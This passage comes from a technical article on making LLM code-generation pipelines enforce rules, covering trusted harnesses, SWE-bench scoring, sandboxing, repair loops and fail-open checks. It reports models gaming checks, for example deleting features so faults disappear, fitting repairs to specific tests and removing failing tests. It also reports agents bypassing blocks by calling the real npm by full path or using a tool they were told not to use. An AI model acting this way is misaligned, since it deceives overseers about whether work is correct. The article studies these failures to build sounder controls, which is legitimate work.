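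The translation seems reliable. Shinde and colleagues ran 361 programs through STELP, and all gave the expected output. By the earlier formula for clean samples, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.8%. They chose programs that fitted their list, so the result does not show how much ordinary Python the list excludes.

The overhead is usually tiny. Over 262 programs, the median delay was 0.19 milliseconds and the mean was 4.93. The mean is much higher because a few programs slowed down a lot. The worst took an extra 520 milliseconds, about 40% of the total delay for all 262. Loops slowed down the most. A bank that handles one withdrawal at a time would hardly be affected, but the delay is worth measuring in a service that simulates months of transactions in a loop.

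### EVIDENT: a test driver with a part for the model

Sometimes the trusted code cannot do the whole job of the test driver, because the setup differs from case to case. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, had this problem with device drivers in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, report many possible errors in these drivers. Most of the reports are false alarms, but discarding a correct one hides a real bug.

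Their system, EVIDENT, has a model write a *harness*, a small C program that sets up what a driver function needs and then calls it. A more precise analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then works out whether the reported error can occur in that program. The program has three parts:

- the driver's code, which EVIDENT takes from the kernel;
- trusted support code, which stands in for parts of the kernel that are hard to analyse;
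- the model's code, which creates the necessary objects, connects them and calls the driver.

The model's part of the harness can accidentally hide a bug. One driver checked that a value was at most 16 before using it as a loop limit. Negative numbers passed this check, and some became positive numbers above 16 when the driver stored them in a smaller data type. A model that sets up the input might sensibly assume a value from 0 to 16. The analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the bug would still be in the kernel.

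The model writes `x = abstract_value(x)` instead of choosing a number for `x`, and the support code makes the analyser consider every value that the type of `x` can hold. EVIDENT also checks that the model's code doesn't narrow that range afterwards, and that the analysis reaches the reported line without skipping a reported step. If the model cannot repair a harness that fails these checks, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

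The researchers used 200 real warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. With GPT-5.5 as the model, they also tried versions that gave it more control:

| Who sets the input values | Tests of the harness | Who makes the final decision | False alarms discarded | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model | no | the analyser | 116 | 9 |
| the data type | no | the analyser | 99 | 1 |
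| the data type | yes | the model | 98 | 4 |
| the data type | yes | the analyser | 102 | 0 |

Eight of the nine bugs in the first row were missed because the model set a range too narrowly. In the third row, the model could read the analyser's result but still overruled it on four real bugs, three times because it misjudged how C handles integers.

Three set-ups that let GPT-5.5 judge the warnings directly discarded more false alarms, 123 to 127, but also 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. In the set-up that discarded 11, the model had explicit instructions to avoid discarding any. With three other models, EVIDENT discarded 78 to 98 false alarms and again no real bugs.

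Even if none of the 40 bugs was lost, the true loss rate could still be up to about 7%. Li and colleagues also developed their tests on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different model had written those harnesses. Trusted code has faults too. Incomplete stand-ins for kernel functions contributed to 21 of the 58 false alarms that remained with GPT-5.5. In this design, such faults usually lead to extra work rather than a missed bug.

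A test driver for the bank could divide the work in the same way. The model writes the setup, including the accounts and the operation that moves money between them, because these differ between services. Trusted code picks the amounts, including zero, negative numbers and sums larger than any balance. If the model picked them, and had left out the check on the sender's balance, it might well test only a transfer of 30 from an account holding 100, which would succeed despite the missing check.

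### Putting fixed files back

A model that returns a single message cannot touch the types file, but a coding agent works in the project folder and can edit anything there. The pipeline can put the fixed files back once the agent has finished:

```python
agent.wait()    # continues when the agent's process has ended
for name in ["shared_types.py", "test_driver.py"]:
    shutil.copyfile(trusted / name, workspace / name)
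```

The pipeline does not need to check whether the agent changed these files. If the agent added a field to a shared type and used it in the bank, the bank will now fail, so the tests must run after this step.

The best-known example of this technique is *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Its makers collected changes that developers had made to resolve reported issues, and split each change into the fix and the tests. The model receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. Scoring then works as follows, according to the source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API*:

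1. The scoring program starts a fresh container with the old version of the project.
2. It applies the model's change.
3. It copies in its own script, which runs the developers' tests and records whether the test command succeeded.
4. It compares the results with two lists, one of tests that must start to pass and one of tests that must still pass.
5. It deletes the container.

The procedure originally added the tests before the model's change, so any edit the model made to a test file would have been applied after them. It now adds the developers' version of the test files last.

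The scoring program also has to detect when the tests never ran. One of its modes counts a test missing from the log as passed. If the tests need a browser and it fails to start, every test is missing and a useless change would get full marks. SWE-bench therefore discards a run whose log contains no results and no sign that the tests started.

More cleanup is needed when an agent edits the project directly. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared sets of tools for coding agents on SWE-bench tasks. They deleted the project's version history before the agent started so that it could not look up the real fix. After the agent's process ended, they restored every file that the tests would change and removed any file that occupied the path of a new test. They then added the tests and confirmed that the test program found at least one.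 If the tests could not be added or the program found none, the run counted as a failure. Such a check is *fail-closed*, meaning that the output does not get through if the check itself breaks.

### Why a separate process gives a stronger guarantee

The function `run` puts trusted and generated code in one Python process, where they share memory and permissions, and Python has no firm barrier between them. The generated code could change the log, the guard on `open` and the results, by accident or by design, because they are all ordinary objects it can reach. An endless loop in the bank also stops the trusted code. Guards in the same process help against common mistakes, but they guarantee little about code that does something unusual.

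Running the log and the bank in separate processes solves two problems that the trusted subclass left open. The trusted process records a request in the log, sends it as JSON text to the process that runs the bank, and waits for a reply. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so the bank has no access to the log's memory. If no reply arrives within, say, five seconds, the trusted process can shut down the bank's process.

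Two processes on one computer may still share files and a network connection. The container that the first section proposed for rule 5 takes those away:

```
docker run -i --rm --network none --read-only service-image python driver.py
```

The service now has no network access and cannot write to the container's files. It can still read some of them because Python has to load its own libraries, so the developers keep all other files out of the container.

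| Where the generated code runs | What it still shares with the trusted code |
|---|---|
| In the same process | memory, permissions, files and network |
| In a separate process | files and network, unless the developers restrict them |
| In a container | the core of the operating system |
| On a separate machine | the connection between the two |

Stronger isolation takes more time and effort. Shinde and colleagues point out that starting a container for every request adds delay and that network access is hard to secure, and they recommend combining several protections. The simulated services could each keep one container for a whole session, so that the startup delay occurs once per session instead of on every request. But then anything a service leaves behind is still there for the next experiment. Yang and colleagues avoid this by storing each run's changes in a separate file system layer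 and deleting it afterwards.

Isolation protects the trusted code, but the bank's answers can still be false. For example, a bank in a sealed container can report a balance of 70 when it has stored −20. To enforce rule 7, the trusted process could hold the balances and allow the bank only to request changes. It would refuse any change that takes an account below zero, so no fault in the generated code could break the rule. However, the developers would then have to write more of the bank themselves.

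### Letting ordinary code control the order of work

Some instructions cover the model's working process rather than the code it writes. Qi and colleagues give examples from one of their own agents: run the linter before any commit, run the tests before pushing changes to the shared project, and merge only after the automatic build succeeds. They write that agents tend to forget such rules first, because following them depends on keeping track of the current step. Voria and colleagues also reported low compliance with such rules.

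An ordinary program can carry out the sequence itself:

```python
def finish(task):
    agent.implement(task)
    if not run_tests():
        return "stopped: the tests failed"
    git_commit(task)
    return "committed"
```

Only the first step needs a model. Python runs the lines in order, so this function never commits code before the tests have passed.

The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to commit. Developers can block the command, which the next section covers, or give the agent a copy of the project and take back only the files it changed. Asking the agent not to use a tool is weaker than removing the tool, because the agent may still use it. In the comparison of tools, Claude Code had a setting that removed its editing tools, but Codex had no such setting for one of its editing tools, so Yang and colleagues told it in the prompt not to use that tool. Codex mostly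 complied, with recorded use below 1% but not zero.

*GenAI-based development platform*, by the software architect Chris Richardson (2026), calls this arrangement the *coding agent sandwich*. The top slice is plain code that controls the workflow, the filling is the coding agent, and the bottom slice is ordinary tools that the agent uses, such as test runners. Richardson's program works through a plan one task at a time. In each round it waits for the automatic build, deals with a failed build or review comments, picks the next task, has the agent implement it and pushes the result. An agent given such a workflow in a single prompt would sometimes stop partway.

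The program calls the agent to fix a failed build, respond to comments, implement a task or commit changes. The commit job includes the checklist to complete before a commit, so compliance with a rule to test first would still depend on the agent, although the build in the next round may reveal a broken commit. Moving the tests and the commit into the top slice, as `finish` does, removes that dependence.

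*LLM-as-Code*, by Qi and colleagues, describes a second benefit of this arrangement. Each call to the model receives the chain of steps that led to it and short summaries of the steps already finished, instead of the whole history. A call that writes `do_withdraw` then needs no rules about builds or reviews. Models follow short lists of rules better than long ones, so they should follow the remaining rules more reliably.

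The paper's main evidence comes from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a computer through its screen. An agent built in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of the tasks in three categories, with at most 15 steps per task. The same model controlling its own loop completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the change in loop control.

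A fixed sequence of steps can fail when a task needs a step that nobody foresaw. Suppose the tests for a new feature cannot run until someone updates a database. A program with no step for this will report failed tests every time, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps might notice the problem and update the database. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be better at directing work with no known stages, such as open-ended research.

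For other work, they reply that a program does not have to fix every step in advance. The model can choose the next stage from a list, and the program can branch on the answer. An exploratory stage can run as a loop in which the model picks each action and the program limits the number of rounds. Inside `agent.implement`, the agent could update the database if it has access to one, but the order of testing and committing would stay fixed.

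This answers much of the objection, but the model can still choose the wrong stage, and a task will still stop if it needs a stage that isn't on the list. In a pipeline that nobody watches, a stopped task is usually better than an untested commit, because developers can find the stopped task in the log, while the untested commit looks like any other.

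## What does checking the output and sending it back achieve?

A pipeline that stops after a failed test keeps the faulty code out, but it still has no service. It can instead send the code back to the model with a description of the fault. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, call this a repair loop. For the simulated services, it might look like this:

```python
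def generate(spec, limit=5):
    prompt = build_prompt(spec)
    for attempt in range(limit):
        source = ask_model(prompt)
        faults = check(source)
        if not faults:
            return source
        prompt = build_prompt(spec, source, faults)
    raise RuntimeError("no acceptable service")
```

The last line matters. If the function returned the latest attempt anyway, the check would enforce nothing.

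The function `check` can combine several tools:

| Check | What it does | A fault it could find in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | tests whether the text is valid Python | a missing bracket |
| Type checker | compares the kinds of data that the code passes around | `call` returns text instead of a dictionary |
| Linter | searches the code for listed patterns | a `raise` inside an operation |
| Dependency rules | compare each file's imports with a list | an import of a networking library |
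| Tests | run the code and compare the results | a refused withdrawal that is missing from the log |
| Judge model | reads the code and the rule and gives a verdict | a snapshot that omits part of the state |

Even simple checks can find many faults in generated code. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 generated Python files that used fast-changing libraries in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*. They found at least one import fault in 84 of the files, most often a wrong path to a real component. Their loop compiles each file, confirms that its packages exist and has a model compare the imports with current documentation. It cut library faults by 38% to 55% across five models, in about two rounds. The model also received the documentation before it wrote any code, so the checks account for only part of that reduction.

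### The arithmetic of trying again

Let p be the probability that one attempt follows all the rules. Suppose that attempts are independent and that the checker never errs. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the loop succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Without a limit, it needs 1/p attempts on average.

At 95% compliance per rule, p is 0.66, as calculated earlier, and the loop would need about 1.5 attempts per service. Of the 300 services, 102 would fail the first attempt, 35 the second, 12 the third, 4 the fourth and 1 the fifth. With about 450 model calls instead of 300, the developers would get 299 services that follow every rule.

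### When the same fault comes back

The weak assumption here is that attempts are independent. Coding agents in real projects followed most rules either always or never, and if the model always breaks rule 4, p is zero and more attempts won't help.

An average can hide such cases. Suppose 240 of the services are easy, with p = 0.8, and 60 are hard, with p = 0.1. The average is still 0.66, but after five attempts about 35 services remain faulty instead of 1, nearly all of them hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example from mathematics. A small Llama model solved problems 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts that it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

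Feedback ought to work better than a blind retry, since the new prompt describes the fault. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python exercises and returned the error message after each failure. Two of them happened to start near 66%, on different sets of exercises:

| Attempts | Formula, p = 0.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
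| 1 | 66.0% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 85.2% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 89.1% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.2% | 76.8% |

Gemini nearly matched the formula for one repair and then fell behind, while Llama fell behind from the first repair. Both are old models, and newer ones may well repair more. Success also depended on the kind of fault. Across the models, about 77% of undefined-name errors were repaired, compared with about 45% of wrong results. The error message includes the undefined name, whereas a failed test shows only that there is a fault somewhere.

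Kiecker and colleagues tested five published or simple tools, one of them in two versions, and allowed up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and those after the first five to seven brought almost none. The curves for one tool looked similar with each of three models, so the design of the feedback seems to matter a great deal. In one tool, when the original prompt left out the tests, the first repair raised the completion rate nearly tenfold. That repair gave the model information that the original prompt could have included, so developers who see a similar jump should probably improve their first prompt.

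### LLMLOOP: five loops for Java

Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, measured what different checks contribute when a pipeline applies them one after another. Their program runs five loops:

1. It compiles the code and returns any errors to the model.
2. It runs the tests that came with the task and returns the failures.
3. It runs PMD, a linter with more than 400 rules, and returns the warnings.
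4. It generates further tests, using either a model or a conventional tool called EvoSuite, and returns the failures.
5. It plants small errors in the code. If the generated tests miss them, it asks the model for better tests.

Each loop allows up to five tries. The program starts at temperature 0 and raises it by 0.1 when errors persist, so the model is less likely to repeat itself. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 164 Java exercises and used hidden tests to decide whether the final code was correct.

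| Stage | Exercises solved, average of ten runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 117.5 | – |
| Compiler | 125.3 | 7.8 |
| Given tests | 130.4 | 5.1 |
| Linter | 130.5 | 0.1 |
| Tests from a model | 132.5 | 2.0 |
| Tests from EvoSuite | 132.6 | 0.1 |

Overall, the share of solved exercises rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, with the compiler alone accounting for about half of the increase. The linter added almost nothing, but the hidden tests measure functional correctness, which an unused variable does not affect. The loop may have made the code follow coding rules more closely without changing this score.

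EvoSuite's tests could hardly have helped, because the tool derives the expected results from what the code already does. If a banking program logs too late, EvoSuite would write a test that expects late logging. Model-written tests in LLMLOOP have a different weakness, because when one fails, the model may change the code, the test or both. It can therefore remove a correct test instead of fixing the fault that the test exposed.

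The ten runs also show that faults can persist across repeated attempts. Without any loop, 76.2% of the exercises were solved by at least one of the ten runs, barely more than by a single run. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give more than 99.99%. With the loops, the figure rose to 90.2%, so feedback and the higher temperature together overcame some faults that repetition alone did not. The loops take time, however, and a full pass often lasts several minutes.

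### What an imperfect checker lets through

Real checkers miss faults and reject good code. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a good service and f the probability that it accepts a faulty one. Iyengar shows that one attempt gets through with probability

s = τp + f(1 − p)

and that the loop delivers a good service within k attempts with probability

(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

The first factor is the share of accepted services that are good. It does not contain k, so more attempts cannot improve it. The table applies the formula to 300 services with p = 0.66.

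| Checker | Attempts | Good services delivered | Faulty services delivered | No service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 198 | 102 | 0 |
| Accepts 95% of good code and 20% of faulty code | 1 | 188 | 20 | 92 |
| The same | 5 | 270 | 29 | 1 |
| Accepts 95% of good code and 2% of faulty code | 5 | 295 | 3 | 2 |

Retrying replaces nearly all the services that the checker rejects, but it also raises the number of faulty services in the batch from 20 to 29. As long as retries use few resources, wrongly rejecting 5% of good code does little harm, and the quality of the batch depends on how many faults the checker misses.

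Hard services make this worse. With 240 easy services and 60 hard ones, the checker in the third row would let through about 43 faulty services, most of them hard, because each new attempt at a hard service is another chance to accept a bad one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same effect with real tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Once they penalized faulty output, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Programs that wrongly passed the tests also followed the prompt's instructions on naming and line length less well than correct programs did.

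The value of f can also change when developers switch models. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but its remaining mistakes are apparently harder to detect. Adding more judge models may not help. In one set of wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges.

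### ContextCov: turning a context file into checks

Someone has to write the checks. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, has language models derive them from a project's context file, in three steps.

First, the program splits the file into separate rules and keeps each rule together with the headings it appeared under. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A model then rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself.

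Next, a model sorts the rules into four kinds, and Claude Code writes a check for each rule:

- *Commands.* For a rule like "never use `npm run compile`", ContextCov intercepts the command. The computer looks for programs in a list of folders, and ContextCov puts a folder of its own at the front, containing a small script called `npm`. The script either passes the command on or blocks it and prints the rule.
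- *Code patterns.* A query searches the syntax tree for a forbidden construct and reports its file and line.
- *Architecture.* The program builds a graph of which file imports which, then looks for forbidden connections, circular imports and misplaced files.
- *Design principles.* Some rules depend on what code is for, such as a ban on using another component's stored settings. A judge model reads the change, but it can only issue a warning.

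The checks run while the agent works, and the agent receives each violation as an error message. Hooks in coding agents work similarly. When a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the action's result and can try again (*YUL*, 2026). However, an agent can bypass a script that intercepts `npm` by name if it types the full path of the real `npm`.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite in three settings, with GPT-5.2 as the coding agent. In the first, the agent had only the context file. In the second, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the agent's changes against the file and gave feedback in words. In the third, ContextCov gave the feedback. The agent received at most five rounds of feedback in the second and third settings.

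| | Context file only | Review by a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average rounds of feedback | – | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Runs that reached the limit | – | 28% | 10% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time to produce feedback | – | 134 s | 28 s |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The checks clearly did not stop the agent from solving tasks, but it is less certain that they helped. The gain of 13 tasks over the context file alone is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.031), but it would not be significant after a standard correction for the three comparisons that Sharma made. ContextCov also made the average task take 29% longer, not counting the one-off work of generating 788 checks.

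Sharma tested the checks' accuracy by running them on the projects' existing code, where they raised 5,435 alarms. People examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% correct. This sample contains only alarms, so it doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

The main weakness of the test is that the same checks gave the agent feedback and judged its final changes. ContextCov derived those checks from context files, but the tasks are older than such files, so a model wrote one for each of the 12 projects from the project's documentation and settings. An agent that keeps revising until a check passes will score well on that check. The 88.3% is therefore the share of changes that satisfied ContextCov's checks, and the share that followed the developers' real rules could be lower.

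The figure is also lower than it would be if each attempt were independent, because five more attempts starting from 67% would then have left almost no violations. The remaining violations all concerned code patterns, which suggests that some of those faults kept coming back.

### Asking a model to review its own work

The 50.3% for review by a model, which would mean that the feedback did more harm than good, may be a reporting error. The paper gives the same numbers for those changes, 151 clean ones out of 300 and 1.01 violations on average, whether the checks or the reviewing model judged them. On the other two sets, the checks and the model gave widely different results, so the paper may have reported one measurement twice.

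Other evidence points the same way, though less dramatically. Tang cites several studies in which models failed to correct their reasoning without outside information.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted rule violations in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Agents either reviewed each change on their own or received the location of each violation and the goal of the repair from an outside checker. Claude Fable 5.1 made a working repair in 45% of runs on its own and in 93% with the checker. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 90% with the checker, at about a fifth of the cost of Fable without it. When a change had no fault, agents reviewing it on their own usually edited the code anyway, while those with the checker left it unchanged.

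Wynter's company sells the checker, although a separate program scored the repairs. The agents working alone also had to infer most of the rules, so part of the gap comes from knowing the rules. *TellOnce* (2026) better separates the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of checking. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of a user's preferences without seeing them, 55.0% with all of them in the prompt, and 70.1% when a program also checked the relevant ones during the work.

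### Code that satisfies the checker

The simplest way for a model to remove a fault from the bank's transfers is to delete the transfer feature. In Wynter's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 working alone made the fault disappear in 80% of runs, but in 44 of 125 runs it did so by removing the new feature. Feedback from a checker prevents this only if the checker also tests for missing features. When Wynter switched that test off, removals by Sonnet rose from 2 runs to 29, and those by Fable from 0 to 17. The pipeline for the simulated services should therefore check that every requested operation still exists after each repair.

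A repair can also appear to satisfy a rule without doing so. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on projects that require contributors to disclose AI use. After one message naming the broken rule, compliance reached 96% or 97% for two agents but only 55% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which often named the wrong company as its maker. A check that tested only for the presence of a disclosure would have accepted those incorrect disclosures.

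In the same study, feedback did little to enforce some projects' ban on AI contributions. Agents that had broken the ban received a message asking them to withdraw their work. At most 23% did, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. An ordinary program that blocks the submission would enforce such a rule better than another round of feedback.

More rounds of repair can make code worse. *SAFEdit* (2026) cites earlier research in which models began to fit their repairs to the particular tests. If the bank's test always withdraws 500 from Ana's account, a model could pass it by refusing withdrawals of exactly 500. Tests kept out of the feedback, as in LLMLOOP's evaluation, would expose this.

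### False blocks

A linter that forbids every `raise` would enforce rule 4 too strictly. A bank service may raise an exception inside `do_withdraw` and convert it to the fixed error form inside `call`. The linter would reject this code, and the model would then have to rewrite a correct service, perhaps introducing a fault, or use up its five attempts.

Developers can easily mistake such blocks for failures of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own checks, all but one of which were first blamed on the model. Of the 28, 24 rejected good work and only 2 admitted bad work. Running the checks on a service known to be correct would catch many of these defects before the batch starts.

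Rejecting correct code does the most harm when the agent gets no second attempt. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software issues. Filtering its single attempt through a judge model lowered that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and nothing replaced them.

Sharma deliberately accepts more false blocks. If a context file contains only "Use pnpm", ContextCov blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer had one folder in mind. Sharma argues that a developer notices a wrong block and can refine the rule, whereas a missed violation stays hidden. This works if someone reads the messages, but in an unattended pipeline the agent may work around the block.

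### Rules that no cheap check decides

Plain programs can check only some of a project's rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects. Only 989 concerned something a program could inspect in an agent's work, and 823 of those were mandatory. A model wrote a check for each of the 823, and two reviewers accepted about 87% of a sample of the checks. Most of the faulty checks applied a rule to cases it does not cover.

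Only 294 of the checks can determine exactly whether a rule was followed, as with a limit on line length. The other 529 look for a visible sign of what the rule requires. Django, for example, requires commit summaries in the past tense. The check accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, and its results matched a human reader's judgments on 99.6% of 3,661 summaries. Other signs are less reliable. One check treats every new class with a method called `fit` as a statistical model, so it also applies the rule to classes that have a `fit` method but aren't statistical models.

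A rule like "the code is readable" has no written standard to test against, so Dang and colleagues left such rules out. They also chose not to use a judge model for the rest, because its verdict on the same work could change between runs. A pipeline can still use a judge model for vague rules, preferably to flag services for a person to review rather than to reject them.

Rule 6 looks vague, but the developers can make it more specific. If they decide that "the whole state" includes the random generator's position, a test can take a snapshot, draw one random number and take a second snapshot. The two snapshots should differ. The developers can then mention the generator in the prompt too.

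## Do pipelines in use enforce what they depend on?

A test for rule 6 helps only if somebody writes it and the pipeline acts on its result. Weng and colleagues, who distinguish prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound requirements, examined how often programs in use meet both conditions. They analysed 496 places where 40 open-source agentic systems call a language model. The systems include the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, the article writer STORM and the finance program TradingAgents.

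The researchers split the reply to each of these calls into the separate outputs that the program uses, such as the name of a tool or the text of a report, and traced where each one goes. Of the 917 outputs, 48% determine what the program does next or are run as code. Of those, 73% take effect without a user seeing them first.

### Working out what a program should check

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who starts from the code tends to overlook whatever its developers overlooked. The researchers therefore needed a list of requirements that did not come from the code. They used four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and showed each one only part of the material:

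| Agent | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | the program around the call | a description of what the call must achieve, without its current prompts and checks |
| Derivation | only that description | the *expected contract*, the constraints that the call needs |
| Extraction | only the code | the *implemented contract*, the constraints that the program states or enforces |
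| Comparison | the description and both contracts | a verdict on each expected constraint |

A constraint entered the expected contract only if the agent could describe a failure that would occur without it. It also had to accept every legitimate reply and cover something the other constraints did not. For the simulated bank, rule 2 would qualify because without it a refused withdrawal can be missing from the log, but a rule requiring short variable names would not.

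Two of the researchers then reviewed the agents' work independently, and a third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked most steps in full and the two largest on samples, making 17,428 judgments in all. The reviewers of the expected contracts did not see the code either. The final data contain 5,017 implemented constraints and 2,699 expected ones.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

The two lists give very different impressions of the same programs:

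| Phase | Implemented constraints | Of these, enforced in code | Expected constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1,450 | 99% | 62% |
| In the request | 1,617 | 33% | 47% |
| After the reply | 1,950 | at least 97% | 72% |

Overall, programs enforce 78% of their implemented constraints in code, but they do not fully meet 63% of the constraints expected of them. The 78% covers only constraints that a program already contains, so a program whose only constraint is a check that the reply parses would score 100%. Most of the unmet constraints are partly enforced. Programs enforce 39% of the expected constraints for only some values, conditions or routes through the code, and they have nothing that corresponds to another 15%.

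For 67% of the constraints in the request phase, programs rely only on an instruction to the model. Some of these constraints are hard to test, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of them, in 27 systems, concern form, which code can always check. TradingAgents, for example, prompts the model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A line or two of code could count the indicators and compare their names with the list.

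Developers rarely make a rule impossible to break. Of the expected constraints that need a capability boundary, only 25% have one, while 40% have a code check instead, 8% have only an instruction in the prompt, and about 27% have nothing. Rule 5 would belong to the 40% if the pipeline scanned each service for networking libraries but left the network connected.

Developers also don't usually reserve their strongest protection for the riskiest calls. In 18 of the 23 systems that allow a comparison, calls that decide what the program does have no stronger protection than other calls.

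### Checks of form and checks of meaning

Only 26 of the 492 calls with a usable expected contract, or 5.3%, meet the whole contract. These systems still look safe in a simple audit, because 82% of the calls have code checks both before and after them.

A basic pipeline for the 300 services shows how both figures can be true. It checks that it has a description of the service before the call and that the file is valid Python afterwards. The audit would find checks both before and after the call, but the bank could still break all eight rules.

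Part of the difference comes from strict scoring, as it does with strict adherence. But the median call meets only a third of its expected constraints, so most calls fall well short of meeting them all.

The main reason, according to Weng and colleagues, is that programs check the form of a reply more than its meaning. A check of form tests whether the reply parses and has the right parts. A check of meaning tests whether the program should accept what the reply contains. Most of the eight rules allow both:

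| Rule | Check of form | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2, logging | `call` contains a logging line | a refused withdrawal appears in the pipeline's log |
| 4, errors | `call` returns a dictionary | an overdraft returns `"ok": False` with the right reason |
| 6, snapshot | `snapshot()` returns valid JSON | the JSON changes when any part of the state changes |
| 7, balances | every balance is a number | no balance is negative after any transfer |

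After a model's reply arrives, programs mostly clean it up or recover from errors. The researchers counted 557 constraints that extract or clean the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a value with a list or range.

STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic when the model answers with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

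*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often correctly structured output has the wrong content. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON. When the provider's software enforced the required structure, every reply had it. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right with the structure enforced and 83.0% when only the prompt stated it, a difference that could be chance. Qwen3-30B got 30.7% right with the structure enforced. Given an order for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, it ordered two with avocado. The menu was small and artificial, so these rates are no guide to real restaurants, but they show that a model can produce the required structure every time and still get many orders wrong.

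Other tests of structured replies had similar results. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a structure on small models' replies turned some visible errors into wrong answers with a valid structure. A pipeline that retries only when parsing fails would accept those answers.

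### Checks that let bad replies through

Weng and colleagues sorted 99% of the gaps into ten recurring patterns. Three would be easy to build into the pipeline for the simulated services.

A *fail-open* check lets output through when the check itself fails. Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The program allows the action if the request fails or if the reply is empty or does not parse. Five of the six routes through this code allow the action. Two later safeguards would block it if they received an error, but the feature has already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

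The researchers found 146 gaps of this kind in 30 systems. The fault is much older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes it to the wish to keep a system working when something breaks. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 failures in large distributed systems and traced 92% of the catastrophic ones to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors, including some error handlers that were empty.

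A pipeline that has a judge model review each service could fail open in two places:

```python
def acceptable(source):
    try:
        verdict = ask_judge(source)    # should be "pass" or "fail"
    except Exception:
        return True
    return verdict != "fail"
```

If the judge is unavailable for an hour, the pipeline accepts every service it generates in that hour. It also accepts a service when the judge replies "Fail." with a capital letter. Returning `False` after an exception fixes the first problem, and testing for `verdict == "pass"` fixes the second. The pipeline would then reject some good services during the outage, but it could submit them again later.

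The researchers also found 28 systems that offer the model a set of actions but never check whether its reply is in that set. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepts the names of tools it did not offer. JARVIS, which chooses among other AI models to carry out a task, picked a tool from outside the offered set in all five test runs. The model invented names that happened to exist in the full catalogue, with no attacker involved.

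Suppose the pipeline lets the model request one extra library from a list of five. Without a comparison, the pipeline might install any package whose name appears in the reply. The fix is short:

```python
if library not in offered:
    raise ValueError("library not offered: " + library)
```

The program also has to act on the results of its own checks. Skyvern, an agent that operates websites, has a policy check that correctly rejected a click in every test run, but the code that performs the click never reads the check's result.

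The third pattern is a check that covers only one route through the program. SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply, but only when the reply arrives as a formal function call. GPT Researcher's developers once fixed a security fault by cleaning replies before two parts of the program displayed them, but missed a third part that also displays them.

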